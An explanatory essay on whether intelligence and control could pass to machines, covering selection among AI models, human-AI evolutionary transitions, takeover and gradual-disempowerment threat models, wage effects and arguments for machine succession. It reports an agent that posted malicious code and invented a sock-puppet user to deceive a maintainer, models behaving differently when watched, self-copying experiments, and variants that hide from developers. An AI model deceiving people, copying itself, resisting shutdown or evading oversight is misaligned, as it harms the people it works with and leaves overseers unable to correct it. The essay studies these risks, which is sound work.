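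Tasks that need judgement could limit progress in another way. If people have to spend a tenth of a project's time making decisions that AI can't, the project can't go more than ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Models still do worse on work that needs judgement, and Naam argues that they have weaknesses that show up in real research but not on benchmarks. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. But they also cite a study in which AI sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas would work, so judgement may not be a single ability that AI lacks.

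The same arithmetic explains why progress could look slow and then suddenly speed up. Cutting the human share from 10% of the original time to 5% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 20, and cutting it to 1% raises it to 100. Automating the last few tasks would therefore speed up progress far more than automating the first few.

A lack of data might limit how broadly AI improves. Writing on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress after 2028, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, and people can't easily demonstrate skills that no person has. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in mathematics and programming, where feedback is quick. Much AI research also offers quick feedback, but biology often requires slow and expensive experiments. AI could therefore become far better than people at software while improving much more gradually at medicine.

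METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell which of these obstacles METR examined or how closely. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

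Of these obstacles, only the shortage of human examples is tied to the human level. Chips don't become scarcer, or ideas harder to find, when a machine matches a person, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the other obstacles stopped progress just there. In chess and Go, machines went on to become far better than the best people. AI will therefore probably pass the human level in most kinds of thinking unless people decide to stop it. The evidence for an explosion lasting months is much weaker, because such an explosion requires r to stay above the necessary level and experiments to remain affordable after AI has taken over nearly all the research.

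### Slow adoption outside the laboratories

Most companies are changing far more slowly than AI laboratories. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI*, thinks firms are still working out how to make AI productive, as they had to with other major technologies. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electricity because owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories around a small motor at each machine.

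Slow adoption would do little to hold back AI research directly, because an AI laboratory can use a new model the day training ends, and its staff know better than anyone how to use it. It would mostly affect research through funding. Laboratories need customers or investors to pay for chips, and if businesses don't find AI worth buying, the money for larger experiments could run out. Laboratories would also get less of the practical experience that could help models do ordinary jobs.

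Even machines far more intelligent than people would have to wait for some things. A better battery still needs a factory, and a new drug must be tested on volunteers for months or years to see whether it harms them. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that, for such reasons, superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology in general. An intelligence explosion could therefore take place inside a few companies while most people's work and surroundings changed slowly, leaving outsiders with little sign of how far the machines had advanced.

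## In what sense could the evolution of intelligence pass to machines?

For most of the history of life, intelligence grew because animals evolved. More recently, it has also grown because people taught one another what they had learned. If AI systems did most of the work of designing better AI, further growth would be mainly in those systems, and many writers would say that the evolution of intelligence had passed to machines.

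"Evolution" can mean progress towards greater intelligence, natural selection, or a major change in how life is organised. Whether the claim is true depends heavily on which of these a writer means.

### From Butler to Kurzweil

The idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life and thought that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He wrote that all machinery descends from the lever, and the pocket watch from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, just as animals descend from simpler ancestors.

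Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would probably treat people well, because they would need people to fuel, repair and build them. The letter is at least half a joke, and it ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. Two years later, Butler wrote a second letter that instead presented machines as extensions of the human body that help people evolve. He developed both ideas in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

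Turing cited *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He argued that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. They wouldn't die, and they could become smarter by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing shared Butler's conclusion but based it on practical advantages of machines rather than on Butler's biology. Writers on the intelligence explosion cite similar advantages today.

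In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that the first living things were clay crystals that copied themselves, and that organic molecules first aided this process and later took over from the crystals. Moravec thought a second takeover had begun. Human culture had started as an aid to human genes, but it would soon be able to survive and grow in robots without genes. He called these robots our "mind children" because they would inherit people's knowledge but not their DNA.

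Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* summarises the series as starting with physics and chemistry and ending with the conquest of the whole universe. In the fifth epoch, human intelligence merges with the technology people have made. Unlike Moravec, whose robots eventually leave humans behind, Kurzweil expected people to become partly machine themselves.

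### Evolution as progress

Kurzweil's epochs are stages of progress, with machines appearing in one of the later ones. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that many predictions of this kind rely on an outdated idea of evolution, in which natural selection drives life towards ever greater complexity and intelligence. Biologists don't think it does, though if it did, machines might well be the next stage.

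Natural selection spreads traits that help organisms reproduce in their present surroundings, and intelligence often doesn't help enough to justify the energy it takes. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Tapeworms lost their guts, and many cave fish lost their eyes, because they did better without them. Bacteria have flourished without brains for more than three billion years.

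The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained in *Full House* (1996) how this could happen without any push toward complexity. Life began near the lowest possible level of complexity, so it had much more room to gain complexity than to lose it.

Suppose 1,000 lineages all start at the bottom of a scale. At each step, a coin toss moves a lineage up or down one level, except that a lineage at the bottom always moves up. After 100 steps, the typical lineage is only about six levels above the bottom, but the highest is above 30. Someone who looked only at the highest lineage would see steady progress, even though every lineage above the bottom was as likely to fall as to rise.

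AI development does have a direction, because companies spend enormous sums to make AI more capable. That is a good reason to expect machines to keep improving, but the improvement depends on what companies want. If they lost interest or governments stopped them, no law of evolution would make progress continue. Bacteria outnumber apes, and the most widely used AI may likewise never be the most intelligent, because customers already often choose a weaker model that is cheaper and good enough.

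Whether people should want the evolution of intelligence to pass to machines is a separate question from whether it is happening. The idea of progress makes it easy to assume that what comes later is better. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) complains that several technologists who welcome machine successors confuse evolution with goodness.

### Natural selection among AI models

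The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires DNA or even living things. Both Hendrycks and his critics apply these conditions to AI.

| Condition | How AI models meet it | How they differ from animals |
|---|---|---|
| **Variation:** individuals differ | Models have different weights, instructions and tools | Most differences are deliberate |
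| **Heredity:** descendants resemble their predecessors | Developers adapt existing models and reuse code and training data | One model can draw on dozens of "parents" |
| **Differences in reproduction:** some variants leave more copies | Some models spread or attract imitators, while developers retire others | People usually decide which ones to copy |

Suppose that two variants of an AI agent are equally common, and that in every round of copying, users make 1.2 copies of variant A for each copy of variant B. After one round, A has 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, of the copies. More generally, if a variant starts with a share p₀ and spreads w times as fast as its rival, its share after n rounds is:

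$$p_n = \frac{p_0\,w^n}{p_0\,w^n + (1 - p_0)}$$

After ten rounds, 1.2¹⁰ is about 6.2, so A has 6.2/7.2, or about 86%, of the copies. Even if A had started as one copy in a thousand, it would have become the majority after 38 rounds.

The result of the calculation does not depend on why A has an advantage. Users might keep using A because it is more accurate, because it flatters them, or because it is hard to uninstall. The advantage only has to carry over from one round to the next. If developers built each new agent from scratch and learned nothing from the last, A's success would have no effect on later agents.

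AI models therefore meet Lewontin's conditions, but so do web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example. Google's Chrome spread because it worked better than Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the same technology. People don't worry that this process will make browsers rebel. Meeting the conditions shows that some variants will spread at the expense of others, but not which ones.

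Boudry and Friederich add that a process can meet the conditions and still be a poor example of Darwinian evolution. Animals inherit their genes from one or two parents and change mostly by small, unplanned steps, whereas AI developers copy ideas from competitors and redesign whole systems at once, with some understanding of what each change will do. Bacteria also copy from others. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares AI's borrowing of code with the way bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation.

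### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks expects the variants that spread to be selfish ones. He defines selfishness by its effects, as behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense without knowing anything about genes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and armies compete, so they adopt the most effective agents and drop checks that slow them down.
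2. An agent with weaker rules has more options. One told "don't get caught breaking the law" will sometimes beat one told "don't break the law".
3. An agent that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a firm's daily work depends on it, stays in use longer.
4. People copy and imitate the successful agents, so these traits spread.

If he is right, it isn't enough for some developers to build considerate agents, because less considerate ones will take their customers.

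Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument relies on two different ideas of natural selection. Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection applies to AI, but he draws his gloomy conclusion from wild animals, whose reproduction nobody controls. Dogs fit that definition too, but breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones, and developers can select AI models in the same way. Butler had already written in 1863 that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals.

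Boudry and Friederich accept that breeding doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. But when systems are bred, the result depends on what the breeders want and how well they can detect unwanted traits.

The earlier calculation shows how strict developers have to be. Suppose variant A spreads 1.2 times as fast as other variants because it is selfish, and developers find and delete some of its copies in each round. They have to delete more than one copy in six to make it shrink. If they delete a fifth, its advantage falls to 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and it slowly dies out. But if some copies of A hide better and developers catch only one in 20 of them, the advantage of those copies is 1.2 × 0.95, or 1.14, so they still spread faster than other variants.

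| Variant, starting at half of all copies | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, no deletion | 71% | 86% | 97% |
| Selfish, a fifth deleted each round | 45% | 40% | 31% |
| Selfish and good at hiding | 66% | 79% | 93% |

The deletions help the hiding variant by removing its closest competitors. Antibiotics produce resistant bacteria in the same way. This kind of selection is one of the main worries in *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), which distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Szathmáry is one of the two biologists who developed the theory of major evolutionary transitions.

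Müller and colleagues don't think breeding is safe either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a statement about their paper, explains that farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk and wool, which don't help the animals escape, whereas AI developers breed for intelligence, which might help AI do so. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that programmers have spent decades making chess programs stronger without making them harder to control. But this is weak reassurance, because chess programs can only play chess, while AI agents write software and use the internet.

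The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to evolving without human breeders. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Boudry replies that people chose the programming benchmarks used as tests, so people are still doing the breeding. He contrasts it with Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasitic programs appeared in Tierra although nobody had selected for them.

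*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, or broke into other computers to do so. These results show that AI can take the step Butler's machines couldn't. But an escaped copy is still far from an evolving population, because its descendants would have to vary, pass on their differences and keep finding enough computing power to run. A large model is also harder to hide than a computer virus, because it needs expensive chips that somebody is paying for.

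Their other point seems more worrying in the near term. Developers mostly judge a model by its behaviour, as a farmer judges a cow, so they can't select against faults they don't see, and testing can easily miss rare ones. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

On present evidence, Boudry is probably right that people still breed AI models, but they don't necessarily intend every trait that spreads. If customers keep choosing agents that flatter them, flattery will spread even if no customer would have asked for it. People could also hand the breeding over to AI systems, which could start choosing which models to develop further as they do more AI research. Boudry and Friederich plausibly expect such selection to be planned rather than blind, but the plans might differ from those people would have made.

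Rules about reproduction would need a way to detect the change. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to assess how far an AI system can evolve, as well as how capable or deceptive it is.

### Major evolutionary transitions

Biologists do recognise a few changes that were much bigger than ordinary adaptation. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight, including the origin of chromosomes, the genetic code, complex cells, many-celled bodies, insect colonies and human language. They saw no general law of increasing complexity behind the list. The transitions have some features in common, though few have all of them:

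- **Loss of independence:** things that could once reproduce alone can now reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.
- **Division of labour:** the parts specialise, as liver and skin cells do.
- **New ways of handling information:** organisms store it or pass it on in a form that wasn't available before.

Language is the clearest example of a new way of handling information. Before language, an animal could pass on what it had learned only by letting others watch. Language let a person describe a poisonous plant to someone who had never seen one.

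There is a fairly good case for grouping AI with language in this respect. Writing stores knowledge outside the brain, but a book on surgery can't perform an operation, and a reader needs years to absorb it. A trained AI model can both store knowledge and use it. A new model can also start with everything its predecessor learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms their parent developed through work.

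It is hard to judge this early whether this is a transition on the scale of language or only of printing. Printing spread knowledge much faster, but people still did all the thinking. If AI models came to produce most new knowledge as well as store it, the comparison with language would be stronger.

Loss of independence is a much stricter test, and AI doesn't pass it yet. People can still have children without AI. AI models need people to reproduce, at least in the full sense that includes making the chips, but they always have, so they haven't lost any independence.

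### Humans and AI as one unit

That could change if people and AI became so dependent on each other that they reproduced as a unit. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) consider this possibility in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Their main precedent is the complex cell, which began when one microbe started living inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and can no longer live on their own.

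Merely relying on AI would not be enough. People can't live without cooking or clothes, and nobody thinks a person and a coat are one organism. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey explains that the combination itself would have to vary, reproduce and pass on its features. He considers three ways in which AI could become involved:

- **AI that lasts but doesn't reproduce.** Current language models fit this description best. They can change which people do well, but humans remain the only part that has offspring.
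- **AI that reproduces by itself.** Independent lines of AI could form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did, and conflicts of interest would be likely.
- **AI that children inherit.** Each child would receive a system derived from the ones its parents used, so that the family and its AI passed down together.

Rainey (2023) points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the last of these would require only a rule for copying the parents' algorithms to the child's device. Parents already hand down phones, accounts and settings, though rarely so systematically.

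The obvious difficulty is that natural selection among such families could work only as fast as people have children. With a 1.2-fold advantage per generation, a successful kind of family would need ten generations, or about 250 years, to grow from half the population to 86%. If a new AI model came out every three months, ten rounds of selection among models would take two and a half years. The AI in the partnership would therefore have changed greatly long before selection had much effect on the people.

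This could happen faster in businesses, which seems the more realistic version of the idea. Companies vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company stored its routines, training and decisions in an AI system. Its owners could then copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff to work with it. The market would favour the combinations of staff and AI that copied themselves best, and employees who didn't fit in with the AI might lose their jobs.

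Rainey warns that the partner that starts a merger may not end up controlling it. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy and have lost most of their genes. People made AI, but if the two merged into a single unit, people could still end up in a subordinate role like that of the mitochondria.

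*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that a closed human group together with its culture already formed a primitive higher-level organism at least half a million years ago. If so, AI would be joining a unit that already exists. Sharing a reproductive fate wouldn't by itself make people and AI a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats whether they form one as a further question about how the combination is organised.

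### Replacement and cultural descent

Machines could not easily replace humans, because AI depends on much more than software. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recalls a meeting at which Marvin Minsky and others argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The paper argues that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it.

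This is too strict a condition for natural selection, since viruses evolve very well using other creatures' cells, but it is about right for machines outlasting people. To do that, machines would need to run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and current robots still struggle with kitchen tasks.

In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president, argues that life has become more complex largely through mergers, and that AI belongs to the collective intelligence people already share through language and technology. He rejects the view that humans and machines are competing species.

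Part of his case comes from a 2024 experiment, *Computational Life*. He and his colleagues filled a simulated soup with random strings of code, then repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program and separated them again. After millions of these interactions, strings that copied themselves often took over, even when the researchers added no random mutations. The experiment is good evidence that self-copying can arise without a designer or random mutation. It is much weaker evidence about whether people and AI will merge, because the strings had no interests and any string could overwrite its neighbour.

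His other argument, that AI continues human culture, has better support. People inherit much from people who aren't their ancestors. Physics students, for example, learn from Newton, who had no children. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so on this view they are more like pupils than an alien species. The OpenAI model that solved two problems with Roman Sauer's technique did what a good student might do.

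The argument is weaker for skills that machines learn by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, never studied a human game. Its play has become part of human culture because professionals study moves that programs found, but that requires people to be able to follow the ideas. The computer-checked proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem is already too long for anyone to read in full. If later machines built on it in ways that nobody understood, a branch of mathematics would grow without being part of any human's education.

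Machines that inherit human culture could still replace humans. Greek geometry outlived the people who invented it, and Moravec expected human culture to outlive humans. Calling AI our heir is therefore compatible with both the partnership Agüera y Arcas describes and human extinction.

### Observations that would tell these accounts apart

These accounts would be no more than metaphors if they all predicted the same things, but they don't.

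| Account | What researchers would observe | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People breed AI | Traits spread when developers or customers choose them, and fade when developers select against them | Fits most models |
| AI evolves without a breeder | Copies spread without permission, and later generations become better at it | Self-copying in experiments, but little sign of later generations |
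| People and AI form a unit | Families or firms pass on their AI, and some combinations leave more descendants | A few elements, such as inherited accounts |
| AI continues human culture | New models do worse without human writing, and people learn from what models discover | Strong for language models, weaker for skills learned by trial and error |
| AI replaces people | Machines maintain and improve themselves, including their factories, without human work | None |

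Researchers could test whether machines still depend on human culture by training two otherwise identical models, one without any human writing from the past five years. A large gap in performance would mean that people were still adding something the machines needed. If the gap disappeared in one field after another, the growth of knowledge in those fields would no longer depend on people, even if people still chose which models to build.

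## Would control pass to machines too, and should people want that?

A machine could be more capable than any person and still do what people told it to. Control is the power to decide what happens and to stop what others are doing, and the people who have it often aren't the cleverest. The physicists of the Manhattan Project understood the atomic bomb far better than any politician, but President Truman decided whether to use it. About 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition urging restraint, but it never reached him.

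Capable people don't always obey, however. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought enslaved boys, called Mamluks, and trained them to be their best soldiers. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and went on to rule Egypt for more than 250 years. Unlike the physicists, they had an army and a shared interest in using it. Whether capable machines would stay under human control likewise depends on what they aim for and what they could do if people tried to stop them.

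### Takeover by systems with their own aims

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that even if they survived, humanity would no longer determine its own future.

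Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence built at full speed would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time.

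Christiano's main reason is that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is only roughly the same as helping people. As models become more capable, they find more ways to get a high score without doing what their developers wanted.

A system like this could become dangerous even if it didn't hate people or crave power. It can usually achieve more with extra money and computing power, and it can't achieve anything once somebody switches it off. A system with almost any long-term aim therefore has a reason to seek those resources and to resist people who might interfere. Bostrom calls this tendency instrumental convergence.

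Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes. To complete a task, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent invented another user to argue that the code was acceptable.

This is good evidence that a model may deceive people who obstruct its task, but weaker evidence of a coming takeover. A takeover would require a goal that lasted beyond one task and probably cooperation among many copies. The institute later reported, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that newer Claude models attacked less often. But their output also described the situation as a test more often, so they may behave differently when they don't detect that they are being watched.

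Geoffrey Hinton, who organised the lectures, doubts that people could supervise a much more intelligent system. He compares it to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and says nature has few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. One example he has given elsewhere is a baby controlling its mother by crying. Mothers evolved powerful instincts to respond, but nobody knows how to give a machine an equally reliable concern for people.

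Supervisors have some advantages that the five-year-old lacks. They can use other AI systems to check the work, examine a model's internal workings and test it thousands of times before release. Christiano hopes that AI systems will help solve the problem during an intelligence explosion. But according to Patel, he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

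His probabilities are informed judgements, and no past record shows how accurate such judgements are. Because machines depend on human labour, AI is less likely to exterminate people soon, but that dependence only partly protects people from losing control. Dictators hold power even though they depend on other people's work, and an AI system could pay, persuade or threaten people to work for it.

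### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any machine rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Workers can strike, and governments have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. If AI could do the work and the fighting, people would lose this leverage even if they could still vote.

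Each step could look sensible to whoever took it. A firm replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so and cut their costs. The government then collects less tax from wages and more from a few AI companies, so it listens to those companies more. The companies use their profits to influence elections and the news, which makes it harder for voters to demand a larger share. A firm or country that refused to take part might fall behind.

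Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent. A government that can pay for its army and police from oil needs its citizens' cooperation less, and many such governments are autocratic. In the United States, by contrast, personal income and payroll taxes supply roughly four-fifths of federal revenue. Oil money doesn't have to have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the income into a public fund.

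Governments already look after many people they don't need for work, such as pensioners. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who have parents they care about, and nobody has seen a society in which almost everyone was economically unnecessary.

People could stop understanding society before they lose any formal power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that in five to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Voters can't correct a financial system if neither they nor their representatives can tell what is wrong with it.

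The argument describes incentives but gives no date, and it depends on AI replacing people in most roles, which AI is still far from doing. It applies even if AI is perfectly obedient, because developers could prevent every AI takeover and still sell systems that make everyone else unnecessary.

### Wages after human-level AI

The economist Pascual Restrepo modelled the economic part of this in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. Employers then have no reason to pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. If an hour of someone's work takes c units of computing and each unit costs p, their hourly wage, w, has a ceiling:

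$$w \le p \times c$$

Consider an accountant who earns $40 an hour, and suppose that matching an hour of her work takes ten units of computing.

| Price of a unit of computing | Cost of matching an hour of her work | Her highest possible wage |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | $80 | $40, as before |
| $4 | $40 | $40 |
| $2 | $20 | $20 |
| $0.50 | $5 | $5 |

Better software would also lower the ceiling by reducing the number of units needed. So AI could match the accountant for years without affecting her pay, then cut it quickly once the computing cost less than her wage.

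The price won't necessarily fall to almost nothing, because it depends on what else the computing could do. If the same chips could earn $80 an hour designing drugs, nobody would use them to replace an accountant who earns $40 an hour. Restrepo also distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "accessory" work, which it can grow without. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the accessory work.

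Even if wages stayed the same, workers' *share* of total income would shrink towards zero. Suppose all human work is worth as much as a billion units of computing. If the economy also has a billion units of computing, workers earn half of all income. If it has 99 billion, they earn 1%. They could be no poorer than before, but a general strike would reduce the economy's output by only 1%. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this loss of leverage.

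The model describes where the economy would end up, but not how quickly it would get there. Its assumption that computers can do all valuable work also goes well beyond what they can do today, especially in physical jobs. And some customers will keep paying for a human nurse or musician.

### What might keep people in charge

Economists often reply to fears of mass unemployment by citing comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 50 reports in an hour, while a person can produce one design or five reports. If the person writes five reports, the AI system saves six minutes, enough to produce ten more designs. An hour of the person's time is therefore worth up to ten designs to the system's owner, although the person could make only one.

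This shows that people could still find useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that they could live on the pay. Instead of hiring a person for an hour, the owner could buy another six minutes of computing. If that cost less than the person's food and rent for an hour, the job wouldn't pay enough to live on. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some work after tractors arrived, but that work was often worth less than their hay. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about three million in 1960.

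Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own the machines that could replace them. If workers' share of income fell to 1%, a 20% tax on the rest would raise nearly a fifth of total income, which might be far larger than it is now. O'Neill and colleagues recommend a wealth tax and a universal basic income if AI replaces most labour, to limit inequality and ensure that people can afford what the machines produce. They quote Hinton's warning that otherwise AI will "make a few people much richer and most people poorer".

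Taxes and ownership could probably solve poverty, but a payment that depends on a government's goodwill doesn't give people much power over that government. Shares and legal rights are more secure, though they also need someone to enforce them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the time to secure these protections is while employers and governments still need people. Laws that reserve public office for people might help too, but they wouldn't keep people in control if a president signed whatever an AI system drafted.

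Developers are also trying to build AI that accepts human control. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight (Mills 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). This gives developers an advantage over the sultans, who couldn't rewrite their soldiers' motives. But the agent that deceived a programmer in the UK test was a Claude model, so the training doesn't always work. It also protects people mainly against AI seizing power, because a system that accepted every instruction could still replace people in one job after another.

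### The case for letting machines succeed us

Some people would welcome succession, in which machines replace humans as the beings that shape the future. Moravec, who called advanced robots our "mind children", wrote in *Robot* (1999) that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". The analogy is with parents, who don't usually think their lives have failed when their children outlive and outdo them.

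Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended a similar view in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, and in a 2025 interview with Patel. He argues that succession is inevitable because nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can stop researchers from working out how intelligence works. In his view, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He thinks people are free to regard those beings as offspring and be proud of them.

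The last step of Sutton's argument is doubtful, since the Manhattan Project's physicists didn't end up running the country. Even if he is right that succession will happen, that wouldn't make it good, just as death is inevitable and people still try to postpone it.

Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, they should arrange for humanity to die out and leave the planet's resources to those beings. His argument rests on the principle that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with a fairly small sacrifice.

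Suppose that the Earth could support either ten billion people, each with a life worth one unit of wellbeing, or 100 billion artificial beings, each with a life worth two. Total wellbeing would be ten billion units with the people and 200 billion with the artificial beings. Someone who thinks the future should contain as much wellbeing as possible would find that difference hard to dismiss.

### The case against it

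Shiller's argument treats creating a happy being as a benefit comparable to making an existing one happier. Many philosophers disagree. If nobody creates the 100 billion artificial beings, no one has missed out, whereas if those beings replace humans, people who wanted children, or wanted their language and traditions to continue, lose something they cared about. Shiller can answer that most of us think we should leave a good world to people who don't exist yet. But we usually assume that there will be future people and that we should treat them well, which is different from a duty to replace them with someone happier.

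Complete replacement isn't much better by this calculation, either. If people kept a tenth of the Earth's resources, there could be a billion of them and 90 billion artificial beings, with a total wellbeing of 181 billion units. Most of the benefit Shiller hopes for is therefore compatible with human survival, and machines could also use resources in space that people can't easily reach.

Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that the machines might not be conscious. They could fill the world with scientific and economic marvels with nobody there to enjoy them. He compares such a world to "a Disneyland without children". A machine's ability to solve problems doesn't prove that it feels anything, and there is no generally accepted test for consciousness in machines.

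Uncertainty about whether machines are conscious is a strong reason to delay replacing people, though it might not be a reason to refuse forever. With these numbers, replacement gives higher expected wellbeing so long as there is more than a 5% chance that the machines are conscious, and a supporter might say this justifies the gamble. But nobody could reverse human extinction if the machines turned out to feel nothing. People could wait until they knew more, and even a century's delay would make little difference to the total wellbeing if the machines' civilisation might last for millions of years.

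A few companies are building these systems, but most people have never consented to give up control of the future, let alone to die out. Teslo (2026) objects in *Handing over humanity* that even optimistic visions of life with superintelligence leave little room for human self-determination. A vote might legitimize a limited transfer of power, as when countries join an international court, but it is hard to see how today's voters could consent to permanent rule by machines on behalf of everyone born later.

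People might be comfortable without being in control. Mills reports that Elon Musk has predicted humans will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent machines. A well-kept Labrador has a pleasant life, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has puppies. People who value choice only as a means to happiness may see nothing wrong with this. But most people also seem to value running their own lives, even when someone else could run them better.

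### The dispute of November 2026

This question became a public dispute on November 25, 2026, when Mills reported for Axios that, according to her sources, some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to give it control is irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once driverless cars are safer.

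Mills also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he had suggested that AI systems might distribute resources to people in a future economy. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

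His rivals had already begun to speak up for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposed letting AI govern society, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car or design a cancer drug from start to finish. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that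 Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman endorsed this criticism.

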